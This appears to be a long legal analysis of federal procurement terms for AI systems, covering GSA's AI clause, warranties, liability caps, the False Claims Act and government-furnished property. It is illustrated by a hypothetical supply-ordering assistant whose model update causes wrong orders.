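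| Prime contractor's standard of care toward suppliers | Responsible for their adherence; no standard of effort stated | Due diligence in selecting and overseeing them | Best efforts to conduct due diligence |
| Duty on model behavior | Commercial efforts to follow the Unbiased AI Principles; no refusals based on company policy | Ensure that the model follows revised Unbiased AI Principles, which also cover prompts and retrieved documents; no refusals based on company policy | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
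| Notice periods | 7 days after identifying a harmful change; 30 days before adding or materially changing a service provider | 7 days after identifying a harmful change; 30 days before a planned material change; 72 hours for a supplier's known violation | 7 days after identifying a harmful change; 5 business days after a third party's retirement notice; 72 hours for a material violation |
| Remedies | Suspension until the contractor fixes the problem; decommissioning costs without a cap | Suspension until the contractor fixes the problem; decommissioning costs after notice and a chance to cure, with the cap left blank | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs up to 25% of the affected order |
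| Accounts | GSA | Letson and colleagues; Crowell & Moring | Wiley; Will; Zava |

It is unclear whether "best efforts" requires more of the prime contractor than the June draft did. Will presents it as stricter than "just exercising" due diligence, and lawyers often treat best efforts as a demanding standard. But a duty to try hard to investigate a supplier is arguably weaker than a plain duty to investigate it. Either way, the contractor needs records. Wiley lists documented due diligence, along with flow-down and subcontractor attestations, among the ways to show compliance.

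For the supply assistant, most of this depends on who hosts the model. If the developer hosts it, every supply order passes through the developer's computers, so the developer handles government data and the integrator must flow the clause down to it. GSA's definition depends on what the supplier does with the data, so the developer would gain little by arguing that the integrator's subscription serves many customers, though that argument has some force under the defense statute. The integrator still has to get the developer to agree, but it can point out that competing integrators need the same terms for their GSA contracts.

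The integrator has seven calendar days to notify the government after it identifies a change that materially weakens safeguards, performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects. Zava points out that the clause does not require advance warning. If the developer updates the model on May 1 and the integrator's tests find the fault on May 11, notice is due on May 18, by which time the assistant may have been filing wrong orders for more than two weeks. If the integrator never tests the model, it may never identify the change, and the seven days will not start. If the integrator copies the same term into its agreement with the developer, the two periods could run one after the other, and the agency could hear up to 14 days after the developer first identified the change.

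Neither Will nor Zava reports that the final text keeps the June requirement of 30 days' notice before planned changes. For retirements, it keeps the March requirement that the contractor make reasonable efforts to provide 30 or 15 days with the successor model. If a third party controls the retirement, the contractor must instead pass on that firm's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available.

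How well this works depends on how much warning the developer gives. Zava cites a notice Anthropic sent to developers on September 30, 2026, saying it would retire one of its Claude models on November 30. An integrator using that model would have had until October 7 to tell its agency, leaving the agency 54 days to test the replacement. However, the clause doesn't set a minimum notice period for the developer. If a developer gave ten days' warning, the integrator could comply fully and still leave the agency only three or four days for testing.

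GSA therefore gave the integrators part of what they wanted. It stopped treating them as though they controlled a developer's retirement dates. It also added a duty to give the agency guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed. That comes close to the shared responsibility the software industry had asked for. But the clause still takes precedence over conflicting commercial terms, and the prime contractor remains responsible for implementing it. This suggests that GSA did not adopt the Coalition's safe harbor.

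### A developer that licenses only the weights

If the developer instead gives the integrator a copy of the model's weights, and the integrator runs them on its own computers, the developer never sees a supply order. Summaries of the final text imply different answers on whether the developer then has any duty. Wiley's description of the flow-down requirement mentions subcontractors that do AI design and development, which the developer has done. Will reports that flow-down applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data.

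The definition of "subcontractor" resolves most of this. To meet it, a firm must supply something in connection with the contract and must itself process, transmit or handle government data. The list of AI tasks narrows the group further. A developer that only licenses weights has performed a listed task but doesn't meet the definition, so on Wiley's account of the wording, the integrator has no duty to flow the clause down to it. Nvidia wanted this result. Under the March draft, the developer would have counted as a service provider, and the integrator would have answered for it. Under the June draft, the developer would have had its own companion clause.

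The exemption for open models is consistent with leaving developers that never touch government data outside the clause. Requirements about a model's origin, ownership or foreign control need not flow down for openly licensed software components or for a "fully open" model, one whose developer publishes its code and data as well as its weights. Models with only public weights are not exempt. Even if the developer is outside the clause, the exemption matters to a cloud company that runs a fully open model on government data. That company is a subcontractor, and without the exemption it would have to accept terms about the origin of a model it did not make.

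A developer can lose this position fairly easily. It handles government data if its engineers examine a failed supply order to help the integrator fix a fault, or if the integrator sends it past orders for fine-tuning. Whether usage reports count as government data is less clear. The final text excludes technical system-level information from the government's data, but it also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. The definition closely follows Tillipman's proposal. A monthly billing total probably falls outside the definition, but hourly counts of orders from each base might show that a unit is preparing to move.

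Leaving this developer out makes sense in a clause about protecting data, since the developer has none to protect. The omission fits less well with the terms on model behavior, which require the contractor to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model for accuracy. The integrator did not train the model, and the developer that did has promised the government nothing. In practice, the integrator can choose a suitable model, configure it carefully, test it, and decide when to install updates.

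### Testing, suspension and the 25 percent cap

The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its users have set it up, with their instructions, documents and settings. The March draft required the contractor to provide the tools for this. Under the final text, the contractor must use best efforts to provide them. The tests may cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. An agency could use this right to run past supply orders through the assistant after every known model change. It would then rely less on the integrator to identify faults.

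The agency could not tell from a failed test whether the model, the instructions or the parts catalogue was at fault. Another paragraph of the clause may help. For systems that take actions, the contractor must make available a summary of the intermediate steps the system recorded, including which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. If the orders went wrong on the day requests began going to a new model, the developer's update becomes the likely cause. The clause states that such a summary is not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The summary also covers only what the system records, so an integrator that keeps poor logs will have little to hand over.

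The power to test for ideological content worries some of the groups that commented. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and that it could become a way to reject vendors. GSA removed most references to the Unbiased AI Principles, and Tillipman said the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. Contractors must still supply documentation about the principles on request. Neither Will nor Zava mentions a ban on refusals in the final text, which is some evidence that GSA dropped it but not proof.

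If the government dislikes what it finds, it can suspend use of the model at any time. The earlier drafts allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. A suspension could be expensive for the integrator even if the model turns out to be sound, because the integrator's agreement with the developer may require it to keep paying about $33,000 a month for access.

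After a termination for cause, the contractor may also owe decommissioning costs of up to 25 percent of the affected order. The limit on the $20 million supply order is $5 million, or twelve and a half years of the developer's fee. The integrator would pay only the actual cost of removing the system, which might be far less. Decommissioning costs do not include the $3 million that the agency lost on wrong orders, so the agency would need some other contract term, such as a warranty, to recover that money.

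### In force before the rulemaking

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, so it took effect without a formal rulemaking. The June notice had described the draft as a way to gather feedback before a deviation, a rulemaking or both. In an earlier version of the covering memo, *RGO-2026-01* (2026), GSA told readers not to expect marked-up comparisons of the old and new regulations and encouraged them to use AI tools to find the differences.

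GSA scheduled the clause to enter the Multiple Award Schedule through Refresh 34 on November 6. Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* also reported that the update was planned for November. GSA has delayed such plans before, postponing the March draft from one update to the next and delaying Refresh 33. The November date alone therefore does not establish that the clause is now in Schedule contracts.

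The formal rulemaking had apparently not begun by late November. Will reported at the start of October that its dates were unknown, and on November 27 Zava still described it as yet to come. It will include another round of public comment, in which integrators can ask again for a safe harbor and critics of the data test can argue for putting developers back in the clause. Until then, contracting officers can decide whether to add the clause to contracts that GSA signed before it took effect. An integrator that sells the same assistant to two agencies could therefore have to give only one of them seven-day notice of a harmful model change.

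## Warranties and liability caps

In the supply-order example, how much of its $3 million the agency can recover depends on what the integrator promised about the assistant. How much the integrator can recover from the developer depends on what the developer promised about the model. A warranty is a promise about a product's quality or performance, with a remedy if the promise proves untrue. The parties write express warranties into their agreement, and the law adds implied warranties unless the parties exclude them.

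### The promise in a standard commercial contract

An agency that buys the assistant as a commercial product or service normally uses clause 52.212-4, the government's standard commercial terms. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) contains the overhauled clause, in which the contractor warrants that its items are "merchantable and fit for use for the particular purpose described in this contract." A Department of War deviation has required military contracting officers to use the rewritten Part 12, which prescribes the clause, since February 1, 2026.

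Merchantability is a modest standard. The contracting website SamSearch, summarizing the older rules, describes it as reasonable fitness for the ordinary purposes of such items and at least average quality for the trade. Every general-purpose model makes mistakes, so one that makes about as many as its competitors would probably pass. Fitness for a particular purpose can be a stricter standard. It traditionally applies when the seller knows what the buyer wants the product for and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment. The overhauled clause refers to the purpose described in the contract, so an integrator promises little if the contract describes only "an AI assistant for logistics staff". If it describes an assistant that picks the correct part from the agency's catalogue and orders it, the integrator would have trouble defending repeated wrong orders as normal errors.

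The same clause excludes much of what the agency would want to recover after a $3 million loss. Unless an express warranty provides otherwise, the contractor is not liable for consequential damages from defects in accepted items. Consequential damages are losses that follow from using a faulty product, rather than the reduced value of the product itself. The integrator would argue that the cost of the wrong parts is consequential. The agency could reply that it paid for correct orders, which would make the cost a direct loss. It could also argue that it accepted the assistant with the old model and never accepted the new one. The integrator might answer that the agency bought a continuing service and accepted each month of it by approving the invoice. Neither side could be sure of winning. An express warranty that covered the cost of wrong orders would avoid this dispute.

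The agency can still demand repair, replacement or repeated performance at no extra charge, and can seek a price reduction if these do not work. It must act within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have, and before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. The second condition fits physical goods such as pumps better than a hosted model, because the developer can replace a faulty version of the model before the agency complains. The integrator could then argue that the item has changed, although the agency had no part in changing it.

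The integrator might also blame the developer. The clause excuses a contractor that fails to perform because of something beyond its reasonable control and without its fault or negligence, such as a flood or a strike. An unannounced update by the developer is beyond the integrator's control in one sense, but the integrator signed terms that allowed it, so the excuse looks weak.

The parties can change much of this. The rewritten Part 12, published as *FAR Overhaul*, allows contracting officers to adapt the warranty and liability paragraphs to customary commercial practice. It also requires agencies to buy commercial software under the licenses that sellers customarily offer the public, if those licenses comply with federal law and meet the government's needs. A developer selling directly to an agency can therefore propose its public license, including its disclaimers.

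A disclaimer's effect also depends on where it appears in the contract. Under the clause's order of precedence, an addendum outranks the warranty paragraph, so a disclaimer there can defeat the implied warranties. An ordinary attachment ranks below that paragraph, so the same words there probably cannot. The specification ranks last, so an agency that wants an accuracy promise to prevail over a conflicting license should put it in the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first.

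The overhaul removed a safeguard from Part 12. Previously, if an express warranty excluded the implied ones, the contracting officer had to ensure that it still provided for repair or replacement of defects found within a reasonable time. Under the new text, officers need only take advantage of commercial warranties as far as practicable. This may change, since the FAR Council proposed a permanent Part 12 in September 2026 and took comments until October 19, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

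### Custom systems and what survives acceptance

If an integrator builds a system too specialized to count as commercial, Part 46, on quality assurance, covers warranties. The Department of War also adopted the overhauled version of that part on February 1, 2026.

The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 46 makes warranties optional and requires their benefits to justify their cost. The contracting officer considers, among other things, how hard it is to detect defects before acceptance, what harm they could do and how hard it would be to trace responsibility for them. These factors conflict for an AI assistant, because hidden faults make a warranty more valuable, but disputes over whether the model or the instructions caused a fault make the warranty harder to enforce.

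A warranty under Part 46 must state what it covers, how long it lasts and what remedies it gives. It can cover a single component, such as the model. If the government did not specify the design, the warranty also covers the design's usefulness, so an integrator could not defend poor instructions to the model by showing that it installed them as planned. If the government does specify the design, it gives an implied warranty of its own. An express warranty in a noncommercial contract must exclude the implied warranties, so a narrow express warranty can leave the agency with less protection than a commercial buyer would have by default.

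Without a warranty, acceptance ends most claims about quality. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 46 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) includes the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, which makes acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, "gross mistakes amounting to fraud" and any other exceptions in the contract. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. A gross mistake is one so serious that a responsible contractor could not justify it, though it involves no intent to deceive. Reporting test results from the wrong version of the model might qualify.

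Suppose the original model confused two similar part numbers in one order out of a thousand. An inspection of 200 orders would miss this about 82 percent of the time, so the agency would have a good argument that the defect was latent. The argument would be weaker for a fault introduced by the developer's later update, because that fault did not exist at acceptance. The agency could say that the real defect was a design that let another firm replace the model without notice. But if the agency could have learned of that design from the documentation, the defect was not latent.

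If an exception applies, the government can require the contractor to correct or replace the supplies, or to repay a fair part of the price. If the contractor does neither within ten days of a notice of its failure, the government can have the work done elsewhere and charge the contractor for it. Under a contract for services, the contractor similarly redoes the work or the government reduces the price. Redoing the orders correctly would not recover the money spent on the wrong parts.

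### What the developer promises the integrator

None of these government clauses automatically binds the developer when state law governs its sale to an integrator. State commercial codes imply warranties of merchantability and fitness in sales of goods, but access to a hosted model looks more like a service. Even a seller of goods can usually exclude these warranties.

The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *AI Deliverables and Liability* that sellers of standardized AI products still commonly disclaim responsibility for outputs and make customers responsible for how they use them. Access to a foundation model is among the most standardized AI products. The firm sees more pressure on such disclaimers where a vendor uses AI to perform contracted work, which is closer to the integrator's position than the developer's. The integrator may therefore have to make firm promises to the agency while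 receiving very few from the model's developer.

A liability cap limits what a seller pays when it breaks a promise. The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), a drafting guide for buyers, describes caps based on the amounts paid or payable under the agreement. It recommends a multiple of that amount where the data are sensitive or harm is foreseeable. It also recommends exempting data breaches, intellectual property infringement, willful misconduct and some other matters from the cap. The integrator's loss from wrong orders would fit none of these exemptions.

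An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, would help only if it covered the loss that occurred. The guide recommends one for claims that a model, its outputs or its training data infringe someone's rights. The integrator has particular reason to ask for this because clause 52.212-4 requires the integrator to protect the government against patent, trademark and copyright claims. The guide also suggests asking for an indemnity against inaccurate outputs, but says vendors may refuse. If they do, the buyer can use the refusal to bargain for error detection or human review instead.

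A customer that breaches its duties under the contract can lose its claim, whatever the liability cap. Morgan Lewis recommends releasing the seller when a loss comes from the customer's inputs, use outside the documented purpose, or failure to carry out an agreed safeguard. For example, an integrator might agree to supply an agency with an assistant that files orders by itself, while the developer's terms require a person to review any purchase the model proposes. The integrator would then break the developer's terms by fulfilling its contract with the agency, and could be unable to recover from the developer for a resulting loss.

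Some licenses also require the customer to indemnify the seller. When the government is the customer, clause 52.212-4 voids any such promise that would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. An integrator that signs the same license does not get this protection.

### Where the $3 million goes

Suppose now that the integrator gave the agency an express warranty covering the cost of wrong orders, and that the developer's liability is capped at one year's fees, or $400,000. The integrator owes the agency $3 million and bears at least $2.6 million of it. To recover anything from the developer, it has to show that the developer broke a promise. The table shows how the result changes with the terms, leaving out repair costs and price reductions.

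| Integrator's promise to the agency | Developer's promise to the integrator | Agency bears | Integrator bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clause only, and the loss counts as consequential | Any | $3 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Express warranty covering wrong orders | None that covers the failure | Nothing | $3 million | Nothing |
| Express warranty covering wrong orders | Broken promise, capped at one year's fees | Nothing | $2.6 million | $400,000 |
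| Express warranty covering wrong orders | Broken promise, capped at three times a year's fees | Nothing | $1.8 million | $1.2 million |

The National Law Review guide describes a "supercap", a higher cap for particular kinds of harm, as a middle ground. Covering the whole loss here would take a multiple of seven and a half. The integrator could also cap its own warranty to the agency at, say, $1 million, buy insurance against technology errors, or charge for the risk. If it expected a loss like this on one contract in ten, it would need to charge about $260,000 per contract to cover its $2.6 million share, or 1.3 percent of the $20 million price. This depends on spreading the risk over many contracts, as a large integrator can, and a small one with a single contract might not survive the first failure.

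### The arguments over disclaimers

Vendors argue that they cannot foresee what customers will do with a general-purpose product. Morgan Lewis adds that outputs are probabilistic and depend partly on customers' inputs, and that open-ended liability is hard to reconcile with the fees, especially when damage appears long after delivery. These arguments apply strongly to a developer that earns $400,000 a year from an integrator and has never seen a supply order.

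Developers also face a risk that many customers' systems will fail at once. If one update caused a $3 million loss for each of 1,000 customers paying $400,000 a year, the developer would owe $3 billion against $400 million in yearly fees. An insurer can cover house fires because most houses don't burn on the same day, but a developer usually installs an update for many customers at the same time.

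Defense contracting law reflects a version of the vendors' argument. Under Part 46, the government generally acts as its own insurer when a defect in accepted work damages other government property, and for expensive items such as aircraft and ships it may also bear the loss of the item itself. It does so only where keeping contractors liable would raise the price. The policy excludes commercial products and services and information technology, so an AI integrator would not benefit from it. The exclusion also suggests that regulators did not see the same need to protect sellers of software.

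Buyers reply that the seller chose to use AI, picked the model and is in the best position to test the result. The National Law Review guide advises buyers to delete a vendor's disclaimers for other firms' components because the vendor selected them. This argument is fairly strong when the agency makes it to the integrator, but the integrator cannot simply repeat it to the developer, because the integrator chose the model. The integrator can better argue that the developer controlled when the old version was replaced, and that the integrator could not have learned the date by choosing a model more carefully.

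Morgan Lewis proposes a general test that assigns liability to whoever controlled the conduct that caused the loss. That is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't settle how much each party owes when several could have prevented the loss. All three parties could have done so in the supply-order example, and under this test each would bear some of the blame. The guide for buyers recommends a warranty that outputs will be "accurate and free of any known biases." No developer could honestly promise that for every use of a general-purpose model, and a more limited warranty would be easier to keep and to enforce.

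### What counts as a defect

The standard inspection clause treats supplies as nonconforming when they have defects in material or workmanship or otherwise fail to meet the contract's requirements. A bolt that breaks below its rated load is defective, but one wrong answer does not show that a model is defective in the same sense, because everyone involved expects some wrong answers. Whether a model conforms therefore depends almost entirely on the contract's requirements. If the contract requires every order to be correct, each wrong order is a breach. If it permits five wrong orders in a thousand, wrong orders are a breach only when they exceed that rate.

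Part 46 classifies failures by severity as critical, major or minor. Critical failures are those likely to endanger people or prevent a vital mission. An overall error rate ignores severity, since a wrong brake part and a wrong color of binder each count as one error. An agency could instead ask for separate limits, allowing very few errors in orders for safety equipment and more in orders for office supplies.

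The integrator could warrant a stated error rate on a stated test, such as no more than 0.5 percent wrong orders on 2,000 past orders that the agency keeps secret. This comes closest to what the agency cares about, though confidence in the result depends on the number of test orders. The integrator can offer such a warranty more easily than the developer because it has supply orders to test on. But at 10,000 orders a month, a 0.5 percent rate permits 50 wrong ones. If each costs $6,000, the agency can lose $3 million in ten months without any breach.

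A developer would find it much easier to promise that its model conforms to its published documentation, a common promise for ordinary software. The documentation might specify how much text the model accepts and how it calls outside tools. If the tool calls stop working as described, the integrator has a clear claim. But the documentation may also warn that outputs can be wrong, in which case a wrong order does not breach the promise. Unless the agreement refers to the documentation as of a particular date, the developer may be able to change its promise by editing the published documentation.

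Under a fixed-version warranty, the developer promises to keep serving the same model, with the same settings, until a stated date. This is feasible because a hosted model's weights ordinarily change only when someone installs new ones, although the guide for buyers describes AI tools as evolving because they continually take in data. Running old models alongside new ones does cost money. The warranty would have prevented the loss in the supply-order example, at least until the developer retired the old version. It does not make a poor model better, and a breach can be hard to prove because a fixed model may give different answers to the same request. The integrator would need the host's records or enough repeated tests to show that the model had changed.

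The parties may also need to settle whether an update after award is ordinary maintenance or a change outside the government contract's scope. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), an article for contractors, raises this question and recommends written procedures for tracking versions and testing changes.

A warranty of process covers the work done on the model rather than its results. The developer might promise to run named tests before each release and keep the records, or the integrator might promise to rerun 500 past orders after every update. A firm can keep such a promise even when the outcome is bad, so buyers can obtain one more easily. The buyer bears the loss when good procedures miss a fault. If the firm skipped a test, the buyer must still show that the test would have caught the problem.

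For the supply assistant, the developer could sensibly warrant a fixed version of the model, and the integrator could warrant an error rate. Each firm would then promise something it controls. The integrator would also have time to measure its error rate on a new version before switching to it. This might cost more than a single documentation warranty, and a developer with many customers could still refuse.

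### The False Claims Act

An integrator can lose more by exaggerating its test results than by missing a warranted error rate. The False Claims Act makes a firm liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or knowingly makes a false statement material to such a claim. The government can recover three times its damages plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person, often a current or former employee, can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the recovery. A cap in the contract does not limit this liability. The act applies to other transaction agreements as well as contracts.

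"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard of it. The government does not have to prove that the firm intended to defraud it, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that the test depends on what the defendant itself believed. A firm is reckless in this sense if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claim is false and submits the claim anyway.

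Suppose the integrator states in its proposal that the assistant chose the right part in 99.5 percent of 2,000 past orders, and certifies in each monthly invoice that the assistant still performs at that level. If the integrator ran the test and reported it accurately, a later decline does not make the proposal false. If it tested 200 orders and wrote 2,000, it knew the statement was untrue. The invoices are harder to judge. Suppose that after the developer's update, an engineer warns managers that nobody has retested the assistant, and the integrator keeps certifying the old figure. It does not know that the figure is wrong, but it knows of a serious risk and could easily check, which looks like reckless disregard. If nobody at the integrator had noticed the update, its failure to retest would look more like negligence.

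The National Law Review article lists related risks: implying that a contractor has validated a model in settings where it has not, leaving out known limitations, and misdescribing the training data. It emphasizes the case of a contractor that licenses a commercial foundation model, calls it "proprietary," and bills for development hours it never worked. The article reports that the Justice Department is pursuing AI misrepresentations, but it names no case, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat an inflated accuracy figure.

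The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard demanding and said that if officials keep paying despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence the violation was not material. An agency that saw the failed tests and kept paying would have a harder case. Courts usually measure damages by the difference between what the government paid for and what it received. If the true accuracy made the assistant worth $4 million less than promised, triple damages would come to $12 million, even if the agency had not yet ordered any wrong parts.

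An integrator often has to certify facts that only the developer knows, such as which data trained the model. It can reduce its risk by stating that the developer supplied the information on a certain date and that the integrator has not checked it independently. That statement is true even if the developer was wrong, provided the integrator had no reason to doubt the information. The contracting officer may reject this qualified certificate, but the integrator will learn of the problem before it submits a claim.

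The act can also reach a developer that has no contract with the government, because it covers anyone who knowingly causes another firm to present a false claim. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a subcontractor supplied the prime contractor for Army radio kits with electron tubes falsely marked as meeting military standards. The Supreme Court held the subcontractor liable for three penalties, one for each shipment, rather than one for each of the 35 invoices the prime contractor had sent the government. A developer that gave an integrator invented test results for a government bid would be in much the same position, but one that published accurate results and warned that its model makes mistakes would not, even if many wrong orders followed.

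## When the government supplies or chooses the model

So far in the supply-order example, the integrator has chosen and paid for the model. An agency may instead give the integrator access to a model the agency already has, or name a specific model in the contract. If wrong orders then cost $3 million, the integrator will argue that the agency picked the model. Contractors have long made the same argument about spare parts and sewers. Some of the rules that address it cover property the government provides to a contractor, and others cover specifications it requires the contractor to follow.

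### Property that the government furnishes

Contractors normally supply their own equipment. Under *Part 45* of the overhauled FAR, a contracting officer may furnish property only if this is clearly in the government's interest, the benefits significantly outweigh the administrative cost, the government's risk does not rise substantially, and the government cannot meet its needs in another way. A contractor's inability or unwillingness to supply the item is not a sufficient reason to furnish it. *PGI 245.1*, part of the Pentagon's companion guidance to the DFARS, explains that furnishing property is a risk because the government is then ordinarily responsible for the property's suitability, its timely delivery and the replacement of defective items.

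Under the FAR's *52.245-1 Government Property* (2021), the dates in the contract are based on the expectation that government-supplied property will arrive on time and be fit for the work. If it arrives late, the contractor can ask in writing for an equitable adjustment, a change in price or schedule that makes up for added cost or delay. If it arrives in unsuitable condition, or proves unsuitable after installation, the contractor must send a timely written request, and the contracting officer must then tell it what to do. The officer might have the contractor repair or return the item at the government's expense, and must afterwards consider an adjustment. A contractor that fixes a bad engine without telling the government and sends a bill a year later puts its claim at risk.

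The government can avoid these duties by furnishing property "as-is." The contractor may inspect the property first, but the government makes no promise that it is suitable, and the contractor pays for repairs. A contractor can also weaken its claim by altering the property, which the clause forbids unless the change is reasonably necessary for the contracted work, part of normal maintenance, or authorized by the officer. A contractor that rebuilt an engine without permission would struggle to blame the government if the engine later failed. The government may also substitute other property or withdraw what it promised, and the contractor can then request an adjustment.

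### Missing parts for Army aircraft

In *Appeal of King Aerospace, Inc.* (2016), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals applied an earlier version of the clause. In 2005 the Army hired King, mostly for a fixed price, to maintain eight reconnaissance aircraft in Texas and South Korea. The contract listed spare parts that the Army would furnish. The Army had told bidders that the previous contractor would restock the parts and put them in working order before King took over, but King found some parts missing and others unusable. Mechanics would open an aircraft panel, find that they needed a part that was not in stock, close the panel, and repeat the work when the part arrived. The Army also lacked some of the aircraft's drawings and records.

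King claimed $22.6 million for these and other problems. The board held that furnished property need not be perfect but must suit its intended use, and that King deserved an adjustment for the parts and the missing records. It left the amount to negotiation. The Army objected that King had not sent the notices the contract required for extra work, but the board rejected this because the Army had not shown that the lack of notice harmed it. Nothing suggested that the Army would have told King to leave the aircraft unrepaired. An integrator may not get the same leniency, since an agency told early about a faulty model could have stopped the orders.

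King's version of the clause required the officer to make an adjustment, while the current version requires the officer only to "consider" one. The weaker wording still has some force. Taft's *For Government Furnished Property, the Government Not Granting an Equitable Adjustment May* describes how the Navy promised equipment to BGT Holdings, which was building a gas turbine generator, then cancelled two items and refused to cover the cost of buying them elsewhere. A lower court dismissed BGT's suit, according to Bradley's *Gov't's Failure to Grant REA Can Constitute Breach of Contract* (2021). The Federal Circuit disagreed and held that refusing to adequately consider a request for an adjustment could be a breach.

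King also lost on its complaint that the Army changed flight schedules too often and left it out of scheduling meetings. The board held that the general duty to cooperate could not add a duty that the contract did not contain, and that King had not shown the changes to be arbitrary. An integrator could expect a similar answer if an agency replaced the model on its own platform without warning and the contract contained no term about notice.

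### Why the clause does not reach a model

The clause defines property as "all tangible property" and adds that government property "does not include intellectual property and software." The overhauled Part 45 repeats the exclusion in its scope statement. A model's weights would have to be tangible to qualify, even if an integrator argued that they are not software because they are numbers that come from training, not instructions a programmer wrote. Access to a model on someone else's computers is even harder to describe as tangible property.

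Suppose the agency lends the integrator a server with the weights already installed. The clause can cover the server, though contracts under the commercial rules include the clause only when the furnished property is worth more than a set threshold. The integrator could ask for a replacement if the server's power supply failed, but not if the model misread part numbers. The agency's electronic parts catalogue probably falls outside the clause too. The government must furnish data needed to use tangible property, as with King's aircraft drawings, but the server can run without the catalogue.

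Much of the clause would suit a model poorly anyway. It requires contractors to record each item's location and carry out physical inventories, which makes sense for objects that can go missing. But the paragraphs on suitability and substitution would be useful for a model, and an integrator loses them too.

Contracts often list electronic inputs as "government-furnished information," but that label does not carry the promises in the property clause. A DFARS clause on such information limits what a contractor may do with technical data and software that carry restrictive markings, but it does not guarantee that they will work. The contractor can try to negotiate replacements for the missing promises.

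A useful term would name the model version, give the date access begins, and entitle the integrator to ask for more time and money if the model is replaced. This right may protect the integrator better than a promise that the model is suitable. If a better model performs poorly with instructions written for the old one, the integrator could show that the model had changed much more easily than that it was unsuitable. If rewriting and retesting the instructions cost $150,000, the integrator could request that amount. In return, the agency could fairly ask for prompt notice of faults and refuse responsibility for a model that the integrator had trained further.

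### Specifications that the government imposes

Without such a term, the integrator has to rely on general doctrine, most of it from construction disputes. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. Part of a sewer crossing the site had to be replaced, and the Navy's plans specified the dimensions, material and location of the new section. Spearin built the section as the plans required, and the Navy accepted it. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst it and flooded the excavation. A dam in a connecting sewer had diverted water into the new section, and none of the plans showed the dam.

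Repairs would have cost an estimated $3,875. The Navy insisted that Spearin was responsible, and he refused to resume work. After 15 months of investigation and letters, the Navy cancelled the contract. The Court held that the Navy had no right to cancel, because the government, by prescribing the sewer's details, had impliedly warranted that a sewer built that way would be adequate. Spearin kept a judgment of $141,180.86, including $60,000 for the profit he would have earned.

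The warranty held even though the officials responsible for the contract had not known about the dam, and even though general clauses required Spearin to inspect the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work. But the Court added that Spearin might have borne the risk of the existing sewers if the contract had not included the prescribed replacement. The doctrine protects a contractor from defects in the government's instructions, but it does not make the government answer for every bad condition around the work. In *Hercules* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the doctrine also has limits when outsiders sue the contractor.

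Later courts have limited the warranty to design specifications, which set out how the contractor must do the work and permit no deviation. A performance specification sets the required result and leaves the method to the contractor, so it carries no such warranty. Two decisions from 2025 illustrate the distinction, though neither is binding precedent.

The contract in *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* (Fed. Cir. 2025) contained both kinds of specification. GSA's drawing for a utilities plant directed the builder to match existing foundations, which were 18 inches thick, but the foundation slab had to be 43 to 53 inches thick. The Federal Circuit held that the drawing was a design specification with an implied warranty. A lower tribunal had denied recovery, reasoning that calculations from GSA's consultants called for 24 inches and should have prompted the builder to ask questions.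 The Federal Circuit disagreed, noting that the final slab was almost double that thickness. But the builder could not recover the cost of meeting GSA's ventilation requirements, even though compliant generators were too large for the planned space, because those requirements stated only a result.

The Federal Circuit's *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025) concerned a stormwater system for an Army Reserve center. The builder asked for $1.8 million because, it said, the Army's drawings showed one central system while Maryland required several smaller features. It lost because the contract required it to design the system to local rules and gave it significant discretion over how to do so. It also had to repay $418,406 that the Army had already paid toward the extra work.

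Under the doctrine of superior knowledge, a contractor can sometimes recover because the government withheld a vital fact about the cost or duration of the work. The government must have known the fact, and known that the contractor neither knew it nor had reason to look for it. The contractor must also show that the specifications misled it or gave it no cause to ask. In *Helene Curtis Industries v. United States* (1963), the Army bought a disinfectant powder without telling the manufacturer that it would have to grind the main ingredient, which the Army knew from its own research. The manufacturer had planned only to mix the ingredients, and the Court of Claims held the government liable for its silence. An integrator could use this doctrine if another government office's tests had already shown that a model confuses metric and imperial bolts, and the integrator had no reason to run those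 tests itself.

### The agency supplies access

GSA's USAi platform shows what terms might come with a government-supplied model. Its API lets software reach models from several developers through one access point, and GSA promotes it for building custom tools. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* opened the trial to agencies' employees and to contractors with authorized network access. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes agents that compile regulations, check inputs and make recommendations for contracting officers. A supply assistant could work similarly.

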